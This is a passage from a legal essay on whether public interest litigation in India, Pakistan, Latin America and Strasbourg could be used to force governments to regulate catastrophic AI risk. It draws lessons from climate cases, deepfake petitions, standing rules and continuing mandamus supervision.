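On the declaration, the judges said that the court's 2017 privacy judgment, *Puttaswamy*, already supplied the legal foundations. This is somewhat encouraging for AI risk claimants in India, because the judges did not deny that existing rights extend to new technology. But Bhasin needed an order as well as a right, and the court did not grant even the modest one requested.

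Writing to a ministry before suing seems to have given the judges an easy way to end both cases, but it may still be worth doing. In *Leghari*, the climate ministry's unanswered reminders helped show that officials were doing nothing. A petitioner whose representation had gone unanswered for a year could also argue that the "first instance" was over.

### The deepfake petitions

Goswami had also gone to the Supreme Court of India in May 2025, after fake videos circulated of Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, an army officer who had briefed the press on a military operation. *Narendra Kumar Goswami versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) sets out his requests, which included watermarks on all AI-generated content, a national AI regulator under a retired judge, and a protocol on AI threats. He also wanted a five-member committee, monitored by the court, to draft a law within 90 days and report every quarter,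 an arrangement close to a continuing mandamus.

Kant, who was not yet chief justice, and Justice N. Kotiswar Singh sent Goswami to the Delhi High Court, which already had similar cases. They said that if they took up his petition, the High Court would stop hearing those cases and its work would be wasted, according to Business Standard's *SC dismisses PIL on circulation of deepfake videos of Col Sofiya Qureshi* (2025).

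In December 2025 the court gave a different reason for closing a petition by Aarati Sah, an advocate who wanted a licensing regime for AI tools that generate synthetic images, audio and video. The judges said intervention was not warranted "at this stage" because the government had written draft rules and was consulting on them. They attributed this information to two senior lawyers in the order, which is quoted in The Law Advice's *Supreme Court Closes PIL On AI Misuse*. At least one of the lawyers represented Meta, which had an interest in avoiding a licensing regime.

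The government finished the rules in February 2026. They require prominent labels and permanent metadata on synthetic content, according to *How algorithms capture the youths minds*, a Tribune opinion piece that still calls the framework incomplete. Goswami had asked for much the same labelling nine months earlier, so waiting for the government was reasonable as far as labels were concerned. But Sah did not get a licensing regime, and an AI risk claimant would probably want something closer to licensing than to labelling.

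#### The High Courts

High Court judges have generally been more willing to keep AI petitions open. The Delhi High Court received two on deepfakes, from the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the television journalist Rajat Sharma. At an early hearing it said that the central government was best placed to frame rules, as The Hans India's *Delhi HC grants time to Centre to respond to PIL on AI* reported, but it did not close the case. In October 2024 it gave directions that led the information technology ministry to file a status report on 21 November, the day after the ministry created a committee on deepfakes.

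The timing suggests that the hearing had something to do with it. In the Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the judges gave the government a week to name the committee's members. They told the committee to consider the petitioners' suggestions, study foreign law, and hear from platforms, telecoms companies, websites that provide deepfakes, and victims of deepfakes. The judges wanted a report within three months if possible. Four months later the committee had met twice, and the ministry asked for another three months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025).

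Bhavna Sharma's petition for a government ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot, drew the most precautionary language. The Delhi judges called AI a dangerous tool "in anybody's hand" and ordered the government to respond (Kakkar, 2025, *HC calls AI 'a dangerous tool'*). At a later hearing they pressed for an answer and said officials could not ignore such concerns until they became a crisis (Shivam Y., *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand on Regulating Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek*). The judges were very sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, but they were still only asking the government for its position.

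The Supreme Court can interrupt High Court cases on AI, as it did in Gujarat. Vikas Vijay Nair petitioned the High Court there over deepfakes of judges, ministers and other office-holders. The state's advocate general told the court that misuse was "terrible and widespread", according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC seeks responses on PIL against misuse of deepfake targeting authorities*. In September 2026 a Supreme Court bench under Kant paused the case while considering the central government's request that the Supreme Court take it over, Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) reported. The government's lawyer said the Supreme Court had already halted similar cases in other High Courts. A single Supreme Court hearing could produce stronger rules than separate High Court hearings, but in the meantime petitioners can't pursue their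 cases in High Courts that were receptive to them.

Earlier refusals are also becoming an argument against new petitions. The law professor Vikas Kathuria asked the Delhi High Court for an expert panel on addictive social media design. According to Mishra's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's response on plea against addictive social media*, the government's lawyer cited earlier orders declining such petitions and offered to treat Kathuria's as a representation to the government. The judges doubted that they could set the government a timetable for making policy, but still asked whether it was planning one.

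#### Particular victims and particular videos

Rajat Sharma did much better as an individual than as a public interest petitioner. In August 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled for him in his personal suit against social media accounts that had misused his face and voice. It also ordered Facebook and YouTube to acknowledge his future complaints within 24 hours and act within another 36, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC protects personality, publicity rights of journalist Rajat Sharma*. The account holders had filed no defence, so the case was easy to win.

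The Supreme Court has also responded to specific complaints. In October 2025 another bench required X and a state branch of the governing party to answer for an AI-generated video that allegedly stirred up hostility to Muslims, according to India Today NE's *SC issues notice to Assam BJP, 'X' over AI-generated communal video*. The complaint was part of a public interest case on hate speech, so the public interest procedure did not prevent the court from acting. The complaint identified a particular video and its publisher, and it was obvious what the court could order.

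Verma and Luthra (2026), in *Regulation By Injunction*, observe that AI cases reached Indian courts before India had fully decided how to govern the technology. Injunctions fill some of the gap for people whose voice has been cloned or whose face has been used without consent, but they do little for someone who fears a disaster that has not happened and may not be traceable to anyone.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has dealt with AI in a similarly concrete way. It ruled on a judge's use of ChatGPT in decision T-323 of 2024 and on algorithmic transparency in T-067 of 2025. These cases are closer to Goswami's complaint than to an AI risk claim, since they concern how public institutions use AI or account for it.

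### Why the climate petitioners did better

The most obvious difference is that the climate petitioners could often point to a government promise. The table compares what each government had done before its case came to court.

| Case | What the government had done | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Leghari* (Pakistan, 2015) | Adopted a climate policy and a framework with deadlines | Ordered departments to carry them out |
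| Amazon (Colombia, 2018) | Promised zero net deforestation by 2020 | Ordered plans and a pact |
| *Ranjitsinh* (India, 2024) | Made international climate commitments, but passed no single climate law | Recognised a right and ordered no climate measures |
| Ridhima Pandey (India, pending) | Joined the Paris Agreement and passed general environmental laws | Brought in eight ministries and asked for a power-sector plan |
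| Sah (India, 2025) | Published draft rules on synthetic content | Closed the case |
| Goswami (India, August 2026) | Received his representation | Left the government free to consider it |
| Bhasin (India, November 2026) | Passed a data protection law whose main duties start in May 2027 | Told the authorities to examine a representation |

The judges in Lahore and Bogotá had a promise to rely on, which made it much easier for them to intervene without appearing to make policy. Goswami and Bhasin had no comparable promise, so the judges would have had to approve one or appoint somebody to write it.

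*Ranjitsinh* mostly fits this explanation. The judges recognised a right even though there was no climate law, but without one they had no ready-made standard to enforce.

Pandey's case fits less well, because the Supreme Court intervened even though she had no overdue government plan to rely on, as Leghari did. This may be because Indian judges have decades of environmental rulings and several environmental statutes to build on, and because the government does not deny climate change. In his 2025 petition, Goswami cited the 1997 decision in which the court wrote its own rules on sexual harassment at work, but the judges did not take up the suggestion that they do the same for AI. A prior commitment therefore helps a great deal, but other things matter too, and the court could have acted on AI without one.

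Sah lost because her government had done more about the problem than most governments. A draft under consultation is about the worst thing for a petitioner, because it gives judges a reason to wait and leaves the petitioner with nothing to enforce. The best time to sue is after a government has adopted a specific commitment and missed its deadline.

### Which AI commitments could play the same part?

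India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the government published in November 2025, are an unpromising basis for a suit. They rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, so it would be hard to show that a ministry had broken them. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, is a useful source of facts for a petitioner, but the committee's recommendations are not government promises.

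Administrative documents sometimes contain more specific commitments. In November 2023 the Indian ministry set up a sub-committee on AI governance and gave it six weeks to produce a first draft. A year later the government told the Delhi High Court that the resulting report was still "under examination". A judge could easily order officials to finish examining it by a certain date, but the petitioner would get only a decision about a report, which is far from protection against a catastrophe.

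National AI strategies often have targets and dates, but many of these are for promoting the technology. Pakistan's 2025 policy, for example, sets goals for training people and developing local AI products. A lawsuit to enforce it, like Leghari's over the climate framework, might increase the use of AI without making it safer. Colombia's 2025 national AI policy looks more useful to petitioners because it includes risk reduction and has a schedule of actions running to 2030. Colombian judges have also been willing to treat a fairly soft promise as a duty.

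Summit declarations are more useful to petitioners as admissions of risk than as promises to act. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, India, Brazil, Chile and other governments accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. A government that signed it would find it awkward to deny the danger in court. In *Leghari*, a similar admission meant the petitioner did not have to argue over the evidence. But the declaration gives no minister a task or a deadline, and Pakistan and Colombia, whose judges did most to enforce climate promises, did not sign it.

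Pending bills are an even weaker basis for a petition, for the reason Sah's case illustrates. A bill becomes useful once it has passed and officials have neglected it, as officials in Pakistan have neglected the Climate Change Act. India's next such opportunity may come from the data protection law that Bhasin cited. If officials are not enforcing its main duties after May 2027, a petitioner will be able to complain about a specific failure, although data protection covers only a small part of what worries an AI risk claimant.

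## Who may sue, and are the courts still as open as they were?

India's Supreme Court declined petitions about AI from two lawyers, Goswami and Bhasin, but did not question their right to bring them on the public's behalf. Courts in many countries would have dismissed such petitions at once for lack of standing. Easy standing is one of the main reasons to consider South Asian and Latin American courts for AI risk claims, but the rules differ by country, and Pakistan and Mexico have both changed theirs since 2024.

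### The rules in four countries

India has the loosest rule, since petitioners need only act in good faith on a matter of public interest. Pakistan's High Courts usually require an "aggrieved" petitioner, though judges have often interpreted that term broadly. Pakistan also has a separate route for questions of public importance about fundamental rights, which requires no personal injury. Until November 2025, those cases went to the Supreme Court.

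Colombia's tutela requires a directly affected claimant, though the Supreme Court relaxed this condition in 2018 when it found that Amazon deforestation affected all Colombians. The popular action may suit someone bringing an AI risk claim better than its reputation suggests. Under a 1998 law, anyone can bring one, including to prevent harm that has not yet happened, and they do not have to present a collective danger as an individual one. However, popular actions are slower than tutelas, which must be decided within days.

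Brazil mostly limits public interest suits to specified officials and organisations. Its constitution lists who may bring the main constitutional actions before the Federal Supreme Court, including the president, state governors, the prosecutor-general, the national bar council, political parties with seats in Congress and national trade union confederations. In the lower courts, a 1985 law gives a similar power to prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations at least a year old whose purposes cover the issue. An individual citizen can bring a popular action, but it is mainly used to annul harmful official acts, so it doesn't help someone complaining that the government has failed to act.

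A Brazilian who fears an AI catastrophe would have to persuade a political party, a prosecutor or an established association to take the case. Such cases can succeed. Four parties sued over the government's failure to use its Climate Fund, and in 2022 the Federal Supreme Court ordered the government to keep the fund running. Prosecutors can also demand documents from public bodies and companies before they sue, which ordinary petitioners in India or Pakistan cannot do.

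### The victim test in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights is much stricter. It hears complaints against European governments only from people who can show that they are victims of a violation, and it does not accept suits on behalf of the general public. It applied this rule to climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024).

An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland's weak climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heatwaves. The judges required each individual to have both a "high intensity of exposure" to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection because the state had taken no adequate measures. None of the four qualified, although they were elderly and had described health problems during hot weather.

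An AI claimant would have little trouble meeting the second condition in a country that has done nothing about severe AI harm. The first would be close to impossible to meet, because it requires the claimant's exposure to be unusually intense compared with everyone else's. If an AI-assisted epidemic threatens the whole population equally, nobody meets that condition, so fewer people can complain as the feared disaster widens.

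Suing over harm that has not yet happened is a separate problem. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that people could sue over a future risk only in "exceptional circumstances", which the four individual applicants failed to show. Someone who fears a loss of control over an AI system would have to meet the same test, and by the time they were plainly a victim, an order to regulate would come too late to help them.

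The looser rules avoid both problems because claimants don't have to show what sets them apart. A danger to everybody even helps their case, because it makes the matter more clearly one of public importance. They still have to prove that the danger exists, but as part of the case and not as a condition for being heard.

The Strasbourg judges did allow the association to sue, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. According to ClientEarth's *Victim or not*, an association must be lawfully established, defend human rights and be qualified to act for its members or other affected people, none of whom need to be victims. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, calls these criteria mostly formal. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*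 welcomes associations' ability to sue but argues that the judgment effectively prevents individuals from doing so.

An AI safety charity could probably meet the formal criteria that the European Court of Human Rights set for associations in its Swiss climate case, but the judges justified that exception by the special features of climate change. In January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, the court refused to extend it to associations suing over toxic waste dumped near Naples. The charity could reasonably reply that some residents near Naples could sue for themselves, whereas the Swiss association was allowed to sue partly because its members had been unable to get a hearing in Swiss courts. If no individual can complain about a catastrophic AI risk either, the case for letting an association do so is stronger.

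| Court or procedure | Who may sue over a danger to everyone | Main difficulty for an AI claimant |
|---|---|---|
| India, Supreme Court and High Courts | Any member of the public acting in good faith | Judges may leave the matter to the government |
| Pakistan, Federal Constitutional Court | Any person, on a question of public importance about fundamental rights | The judges are new and earlier rulings do not bind them |
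| Pakistan, High Courts | An "aggrieved" person, often read generously | Judges may not go beyond the petition |
| Colombia, tutela | A directly affected person, which in 2018 meant every Colombian | Proving the threat |
| Colombia, popular action | Any person | A slower procedure |
| Brazil, Federal Supreme Court | Listed office-holders, parties and national bodies | Persuading one of them to sue |
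| European Court, individuals | People with unusually intense exposure | Everyone is equally exposed |
| European Court, associations | Qualifying associations, in climate cases | Extending the exception to AI |

### The Inter-American Court's advice

In May 2025, a year after the Swiss case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the main human rights treaty of the Americas, took a more generous view in an advisory opinion often cited by its Spanish abbreviation, OC-32/25. Chile and Colombia had asked the court what states must do about climate change.

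The official summary of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) advises states to create procedures with broad standing for people seeking environmental protection. Where national law still requires a personal stake, judges should apply the requirement flexibly and consider how exposed and vulnerable the claimants are. When damage crosses a border, people living outside the responsible state should be able to sue in its courts.

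The advice on evidence might help an AI claimant even more. The judges wanted courts to look at which side has access to the evidence and to correct any imbalance, for instance by reversing the burden of proof. Companies hold much of the evidence on AI risk, so without such help a claimant could get into court with little evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Climate Justice Unlocked* (2026) describes the opinion as inverting burdens of proof and letting judges presume causal links between a state's emissions and climate harm. The official summary mentions a reversed burden only as one possible measure, after a judge has compared the parties' positions.

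Other requirements in the opinion would be harder to meet. The court tells states to rely on the "best available science", meaning work that is peer-reviewed where possible, open about its uncertainties and reproducible from published data. For climate change, its main source was the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A company's account of an unreleased model would fail several of the court's criteria.

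#### Future generations

The opinion recognises a right to a healthy climate that present and future generations share, and says that remedies should benefit both. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) highlights the opinion's definition of intergenerational equity as a responsibility to pass on the conditions for a dignified life to people who do not yet exist. The summary says that states should find ways to include these people's interests in climate decisions, but does not say that anyone can sue on their behalf.

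In the passage most relevant to AI catastrophe, the court held that international law forbids conduct that irreversibly harms the ecosystems on which present and future generations depend for survival, and that no state can opt out of this rule. The Colombian judges in 2018, by contrast, were concerned with the living conditions of later people. An advocate could argue that the court's reasoning covers any human activity that threatens the species. But the rule comes from environmental law, and a disaster that killed people while leaving forests and oceans intact would not obviously breach it. The court was also divided. Three of the seven judges partly dissented, and I-CONnect's *Symposium on the Inter-American Court Advisory Opinions Regarding the Climate Emergency* reports disagreement on some of the most ambitious points.

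#### Which states it reaches

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights says its standards apply to every member of the Organization of American States, because they come from the organisation's charter and the American Declaration of 1948 as well as from the American Convention on Human Rights. That includes the United States, where many frontier AI developers are based, although it has never ratified the convention. Taken literally, the court's advice on cross-border harm would let a Colombian sue in the United States over damage that began there.

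That is very unlikely, because the opinion is advisory, it concerns the climate, and American federal judges apply their own strict standing rules. The opinion will matter much more in countries such as Colombia, whose judges already use the treaty to interpret their constitution. It has no authority in India or Pakistan, though petitioners there can cite it as persuasive.

### Who chose the petitioner?

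In *Courting the People* (2017), a critical history of public interest litigation in India, the Indian legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania disputes the view, assumed by the Inter-American judges, that broader access is better. His two main objections are that petitioners who don't have to show an injury also don't need permission from the people they claim to speak for, and that the procedure frees judges from the ordinary rules about parties, pleadings and evidence, which exist partly to restrain them. A judge can widen a case far beyond the original complaint and make orders against people who were never in court. Many of Bhuwania's examples come from Delhi, where judges in public interest cases ordered factories out of the city and slums demolished, often without hearing the people who lived there.

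A case can even continue without the person who brought it. Sheela Barse, a journalist, sued over children held in Indian jails, and in 1988 she asked to withdraw the case because it was moving so slowly. The Supreme Court refused, removed her as petitioner and continued with a legal aid committee in her place.

Pakistan's Supreme Court did something similar in a case that began as an appeal against a 2016 order of the Sindh High Court. It then issued directions about demolishing allegedly illegal buildings in Karachi. The Federal Constitutional Court (2026), which inherited the case, called this an "unexpected turn" that went beyond the issues pending.

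An AI case could easily grow in the same way. A petition about dangerous models might lead a judge to restrict a chatbot that people in remote districts use for medical advice, with nobody in court to represent them. The Indigenous elder who had never heard of the Amazon ruling was in a similar position.

The traditional defence of self-appointed petitioners is that the prisoners and bonded labourers of the early 1980s would have had no case without them. That argument is strong for those groups but weaker for AI, because the adults whom a catastrophe threatens can vote, organise and lobby. It is more persuasive for children and people not yet born. In the Colombian Amazon case, an outside brief argued that judges should consider people "beyond those wielding present political authority", according to University College Cork's *Future Generations v. The Ministry of the Environment (Colombia)*.

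Another reply is that judges can screen out bad petitions. The Supreme Court of India tried to do this in its *Balwant Singh Chaufal* judgment of 2010, in which lawyers had challenged the appointment of a state's chief law officer because of his age. Judges had settled that point decades earlier, and the Supreme Court ordered the lawyers to pay 100,000 rupees. It then set out filters for future cases:

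- Judges should check the petitioner's credentials and whether the claims appear to be correct.
- They should be satisfied that the case involves a substantial public interest, and hear the weightiest and most urgent petitions first.
- They should make sure that no private gain or hidden motive lies behind it.
- They should impose heavy costs on busybodies.

A serious AI risk petition should pass all of these checks. The check on motives might cause the most trouble, since AI companies would benefit from restrictions on their rivals and some of them fund safety research. A petitioner would be wise to disclose any funding from AI companies at the start.

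The filters restrain petitioners, so they do not resolve Bhuwania's second objection, which is mainly about judges. A judge could apply every filter and still widen a case brought in good faith until it barely resembled the original. The obvious remedy is to confine the judge to what the petitioner has requested, as Pakistan's parliament has now done.

### Narrower rules in Mexico and Pakistan

Mexico has tightened its rules on standing. Since 2011, people with a "legitimate interest" had been able to bring an *amparo*, a court action for protecting constitutional rights, and environmental groups such as Greenpeace used this route to challenge energy policy. Amendments to the amparo law in October 2025 require a claimant relying on such an interest to show that their injury is real, current and different from that of other people, and that winning would bring them a certain and direct benefit.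 Someone worried about a future AI catastrophe would fail nearly all of these requirements. The new test closely resembles the European one for individuals, and Mexico adopted it less than five months after the Inter-American Court had advised states in the region to do the opposite.

Pakistan has left its rules on who may sue largely unchanged, but it has changed judges' powers and which judges hear constitutional cases. The first step was the 26th Amendment (The Gazette of Pakistan, *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 2024*, 2024). Since October 2024, neither the Supreme Court nor a High Court has been able to make an order on its own motion that goes "beyond the contents of any application". The amendment also moved constitutional cases in the Supreme Court to special benches and let provinces adopt the same arrangement for their High Courts. A judicial commission that includes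 government ministers and members of parliament chooses the judges who sit on these benches.

In November 2025, the *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) deleted Article 184, under which the Supreme Court had heard cases such as *Shehla Zia*, and gave the power to hear such cases to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The wording about public importance and fundamental rights is almost the same, but the new court can act only if a person has filed an application, so judges can no longer open a case because of something they read in a newspaper. It is unclear whether a letter like the one from the residents in *Shehla Zia* would count as an application.

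The prime minister's advice determined who became the new court's first chief justice and judges, although a commission will choose later ones. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) concluded that the amendment weakens judicial autonomy and expands executive power. Mansoor Ali Shah, the judge in *Leghari* and by then one of the Supreme Court's most senior members, resigned on the day the amendment became law, calling it an assault on the constitution.

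Later that month a lawyer asked the Sindh High Court to strike the amendment down. He complained that the executive in effect chose the constitutional benches, according to Dawn's *SHC reserves order on maintainability of plea against 27th Amendment, FCC*. Any such challenge has to get past a clause in the amendment that bars every court from questioning a constitutional amendment on any ground.

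#### How open is the new court?

The early rulings on access are better than the critics might have expected. In February 2026 the court's registrar sent back a petition by Razia Aslam, partly because he saw no question of public importance in it. The judges held that only they can decide that point (Abbasi, 2026, *FCC curbs registrar's powers on petitions*). They can discourage frivolous petitions by awarding costs. An official therefore cannot dismiss a novel claim about AI before a judge has seen it.

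The court has also said that this power exists to deal with issues affecting the public at large. It cited the 1988 *Benazir Bhutto* judgment for that view when it turned away the heirs of a landowner who wanted to reopen a compensation dispute, according to Dawn's *FCC reaffirms ‘finality of judgements’ doctrine* (2026). An AI risk claim fits that description much better than a land dispute does.

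But the new judges chose to follow *Benazir Bhutto*. Under the 27th Amendment, Supreme Court rulings bind every court in Pakistan except the Federal Constitutional Court, and Malik (2026), in *FCC reasserts its status as apex court*, reports that the new court repeated this point in November 2026. A petitioner can no longer assume that the Federal Constitutional Court will follow *Shehla Zia*, with its broad right to life and low threshold for precaution.

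The 26th Amendment partly offset this for environmental claimants by adding Article 9A, which entitles every person to "a clean, healthy and sustainable environment". Hayat's *Governing Climate Rights in Practice* describes the article as consolidating decades of judge-made law and warns that recognition alone does not guarantee protection. Article 9A would protect environmental claimants if the new court read the right to life more narrowly. It gives AI claimants little unless the harm they fear is environmental, and a government lawyer might argue that it is the only extension of the right to life that parliament wanted.

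### Leghari's petition today

Asghar Leghari could still file in the Lahore High Court, and would now have Article 9A to cite. If Punjab's assembly had adopted the new arrangement, only a constitutional bench could hear him, so he would be less likely to get a judge with Shah's interest in the subject. Any appeal would go to the Federal Constitutional Court, not the Supreme Court (Geo News, *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*).

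A petitioner's case might be taken from the judge hearing it even before the appeal stage. Pakistan's new Federal Constitutional Court can call for the record of any case that raises a substantial question about the interpretation of the constitution, and then make whatever order it thinks fit. A claim that the right to life obliges the state to regulate AI would almost certainly raise such a question. The court's rules require the judges to hear the parties before deciding what to do with a case they have called in, according to Express News' *وفاقی آئینی عدالت کے رولز جاری، اہم ترین قانونی معاملات کی وضاحت* (2026).

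The limit on going beyond the petition would probably affect the case most, because Shah widened the case as he went along. A government lawyer could now object that nobody had asked for steps such as the forester training he told a ministry to arrange.

The new court is already enforcing the limit. It set aside parts of two Sindh High Court orders because the judges had started proceedings against the police on their own initiative and interfered in police policy guidelines, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *FCCP rules high courts cannot exercise suo motu powers under article 199*. The limit partly continues older law. Before either amendment, the Supreme Court overturned an order in which the Peshawar High Court had told a provincial government to devise food price policies and form a committee to review them, as Dawn reported in early 2023.

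Yet a case very like *Leghari* survived both amendments. Haroon Farooq petitioned the Lahore High Court about the government's inaction on the environment, and over eight years the case grew to cover smog and groundwater across Punjab. In February 2026 a member of the court's water and environment commission was still reporting to the judge, Shahid Karim, on the protection of trees, according to The News' *Smog control measures* (2026). The Express Tribune's *8-year climate justice battle at LHC ends* (2026) reported that Karim ended the case that August. His detailed judgment kept a ban on felling trees in Lahore and praised the commission's members, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *LHC issues detailed verdict in smog case*.

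Farooq's case is encouraging, but it began years before the amendments, and letting an existing commission finish its work is easier than creating a new one. A petitioner who wants an AI commission in Lahore today should ask for one in the petition, specify its members, powers and reporting dates, and file a further application whenever the commission finds a problem the petition did not mention.

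## Would a court's continuing supervision work for AI risk?

A commission with reporting dates is useful only if a judge keeps the case open to read its reports, as happens under a continuing mandamus. In *Leghari*, the Lahore High Court used the terms "continuing mandamus" and "rolling review", and compared the case to the writ of *kalikasan*, a Philippine remedy for breaches of the right to a healthy environment.

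Judges in India and Colombia have kept some of these cases open for decades. They have been fairly good at getting idle officials to start work, but much worse at finishing cases.

### How the order works

A continuing mandamus usually has five steps:

1. The judge makes an interim order, which sets a first task and a date without deciding the whole case.
2. The judge appoints someone to watch. This may be a commission, an expert committee or an *amicus curiae*, a lawyer who assists the court and represents neither side.
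3. Officials file compliance reports, and the monitor checks them.
4. The judge revises the order in light of the reports, perhaps by adding a department, moving a deadline or dropping a measure that did not work.
5. The judge closes the case once officials do the work without prompting, or once a permanent body can take over the supervision.

The reasoning behind this is clearest in the Supreme Court of India's *Vineet Narain & Others Vs. Union of India & Another* (1997), a corruption case. In 1991 India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) raided the premises of a businessman and his brothers and seized diaries that recorded vast payments to people identified only by initials, which matched those of senior politicians and officials. Nobody had investigated the diaries by October 1993, when the petitioners went to court.

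The judges thought an ordinary order would be "futile", because it would leave the job to the CBI, which had been avoiding it. In December 1994 they told the CBI's director to supervise the investigation personally and report to them. In January 1996 they added that if the CBI found no case against someone, it had to satisfy the court that it had done its duty. That March they barred the CBI from reporting to anyone with a personal interest in the outcome, including the people who controlled it, so even the prime minister could not follow the investigation.

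The judges also limited their own role. They did not tell the CBI whom to charge, and they stopped supervising each investigation once it led to charges. They made the petitioners' lawyer the amicus, and anyone else who wanted to help had to pass material to him. In the final judgment they turned to permanent safeguards for the agencies' independence, so that people would not have to bring every failure to court.

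The CBI eventually filed 34 sets of charges against 54 people. Most of the prosecutions collapsed because the diaries were weak evidence on their own. The judges had set out only to make the agency do its job, and their supervision achieved that.

An AI risk claimant would start in a worse position than the claimants in the CBI case. The CBI had a plain legal duty to investigate, it already held the diaries, and it was clear when an investigation had ended. A ministry accused of neglecting AI risk may have no specific duty, little information and no obvious point at which it has done enough.

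### The forest case that judges could not close

T. N. Godavarman Thirumulpad petitioned the Supreme Court of India in 1995 about tree felling in the Nilgiri hills, on land his family had once owned. In December 1996 the court held that "forest" in India's conservation law covers any area that fits the dictionary meaning, whoever owns it and however officials classify it. According to Supreme Court Observer's *T.N. Godavarman*, the ruling turned a regional complaint into a case through which the court could supervise forests across the country.

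The case produced institutions that still exist. In 2002 the judges created the Central Empowered Committee, an expert body that now has a legal basis in the country's main environmental statute. They also devised a temporary replanting fund, which Parliament replaced with a statutory one in 2016. The committee's independence was less secure at first. According to Deccan Herald's *Who guards the forests*, serving officers largely ran it in its early years, and many people saw it as an extension of the court.

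But the judges never finished the case, and Thirumulpad died aged 86 with his own grievance unresolved. By April 2026 the case had more than 800 pending applications, many of them almost 25 years old. An order of the Supreme Court of India (2025) lists applications connected with a monitoring report from October 2002.

The applications also depend on each other. One asks for permission to run a night safari in a tiger reserve in the Aravalli hills. Before deciding it, the judges would have to settle where the Aravallis begin and how wide the reserve's buffer zones are, and assess an expert report on the proposal.

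In April 2026 the judges gave up on closing the case in one judgment and set up a process to sort the pending applications. Every lawyer with a pending application had to fill in an online form by 31 May explaining, among other things, why a lower court could not deal with it. If a lawyer did not reply, the court would presume the application no longer mattered and dismiss it. The judges accepted that pulling local disputes into the top court had made justice slower and harder to reach.

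The 1996 order required each state to set up an expert committee to identify its forests, and some of that work is still unfinished. According to ETV Bharat's *SC To Test 'Forest' Definition Under Amended Conservation Act* (2026), in September 2026 the judges told states without expert panels to form them and complete a consolidated record of forest land, now under rules from 2023. At the same hearing they left disputes over individual plots to the High Courts.

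#### Three older cases

A month before that sorting order, the same chief justice had closed three cases that the environmental lawyer M. C. Mehta brought in the 1980s. One began with the yellowing of the Taj Mahal's marble. In the judgment closing it, which Supreme Court Observer's *Taj Trapezium PIL Reorganised* (2026) reproduces, the judges conceded that recent proceedings had only a limited connection with what Mehta originally requested. Another concerned Delhi's air, and The Wire's *Forty years, one file* described its closure as the end of a 40-year experiment in judicial environmental governance.

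That description is premature, because the judges replaced the Taj case with four new cases and the air case with five, and wrote that they did not mean "to abbreviate judicial oversight". The air case did lead to a specialist air quality commission, which Parliament gave a statutory basis in 2021. But according to Supreme Court Observer's *Continuing Mandamus and Docket Management* (2026), the judges only said in 2026 that reports should normally circulate a week before each hearing, with a chart of the findings and of what the court is being asked to do.

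The air judgment also notes that some applications in the backlog existed only because earlier orders had made people ask for the court's permission. An AI order could easily have the same effect. If a judge barred ministries from using any "high-risk" system without the court's permission, every hospital and police force that wanted one would have to apply, and the judge would soon have little time left for the catastrophic risks that prompted the case.

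### Colombia, Argentina and Brazil

Colombia has a more deliberate system. On 22 January 2004 its Constitutional Court issued ruling T-025, about people displaced by the armed conflict. *20 años de la Declaratoria del Estado de Cosas Inconstitucional*, published by the state agency for victims, Unidad para las Víctimas, credits displaced people's persistence for the decision. The court declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs", which means that violations are so widespread, and so rooted in structural failures of the state, that helping one claimant at a time will not end them.

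A special chamber of three judges monitors compliance with the ruling and issued a further order as recently as 2025. In 2023 one of its judges summoned the heads of the victims' agency, the national planning department and the state's main oversight bodies to a session on how to collect and discuss the data, according to the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1291 de 2023* (2023). She also invited a follow-up commission from civil society and two representatives of the victims. Few judges have made this much effort to hear from the people affected, but the court might have been expected to settle its method sooner than 19 years after the ruling.

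Living conditions for displaced people remain poor. The civil society commission's fourth national survey, in 2023, found very high rates of poverty among them, according to Salamanca's *Persistencia del Estado de Cosas Inconstitucional en el caso del desplazamiento*. In *Auto 244 de 2025*, the Corte Constitucional was still asking for more information about displaced people, and for information on the safety of people who had signed the 2016 peace agreement.

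It would be unfair to blame the court for all of this, since armed groups kept forcing people to leave and judges cannot order them to stop. Health care is a better test, because the government runs or regulates most of the system. A 2008 ruling, T-760, gave the authorities general orders to reform it. In December 2025, 17 years later, the court reviewed compliance and opened contempt proceedings (Corte Constitucional, *Auto 2049 de 2025*, 2025).

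In Argentina the best-known example is the Riachuelo, a badly polluted river in greater Buenos Aires. In 2008 the Supreme Court ordered the river basin authority to clean it up and made the authority's president personally liable for daily fines if it missed deadlines. The court put a single federal judge in charge of enforcement and had the ombudsman coordinate a group of citizens' organisations to monitor the work. In 2012 that judge was taken off the case after press reports that firms linked to his relatives had won clean-up contracts. The Supreme Court ended its own supervision in October 2024, when the river was still polluted.

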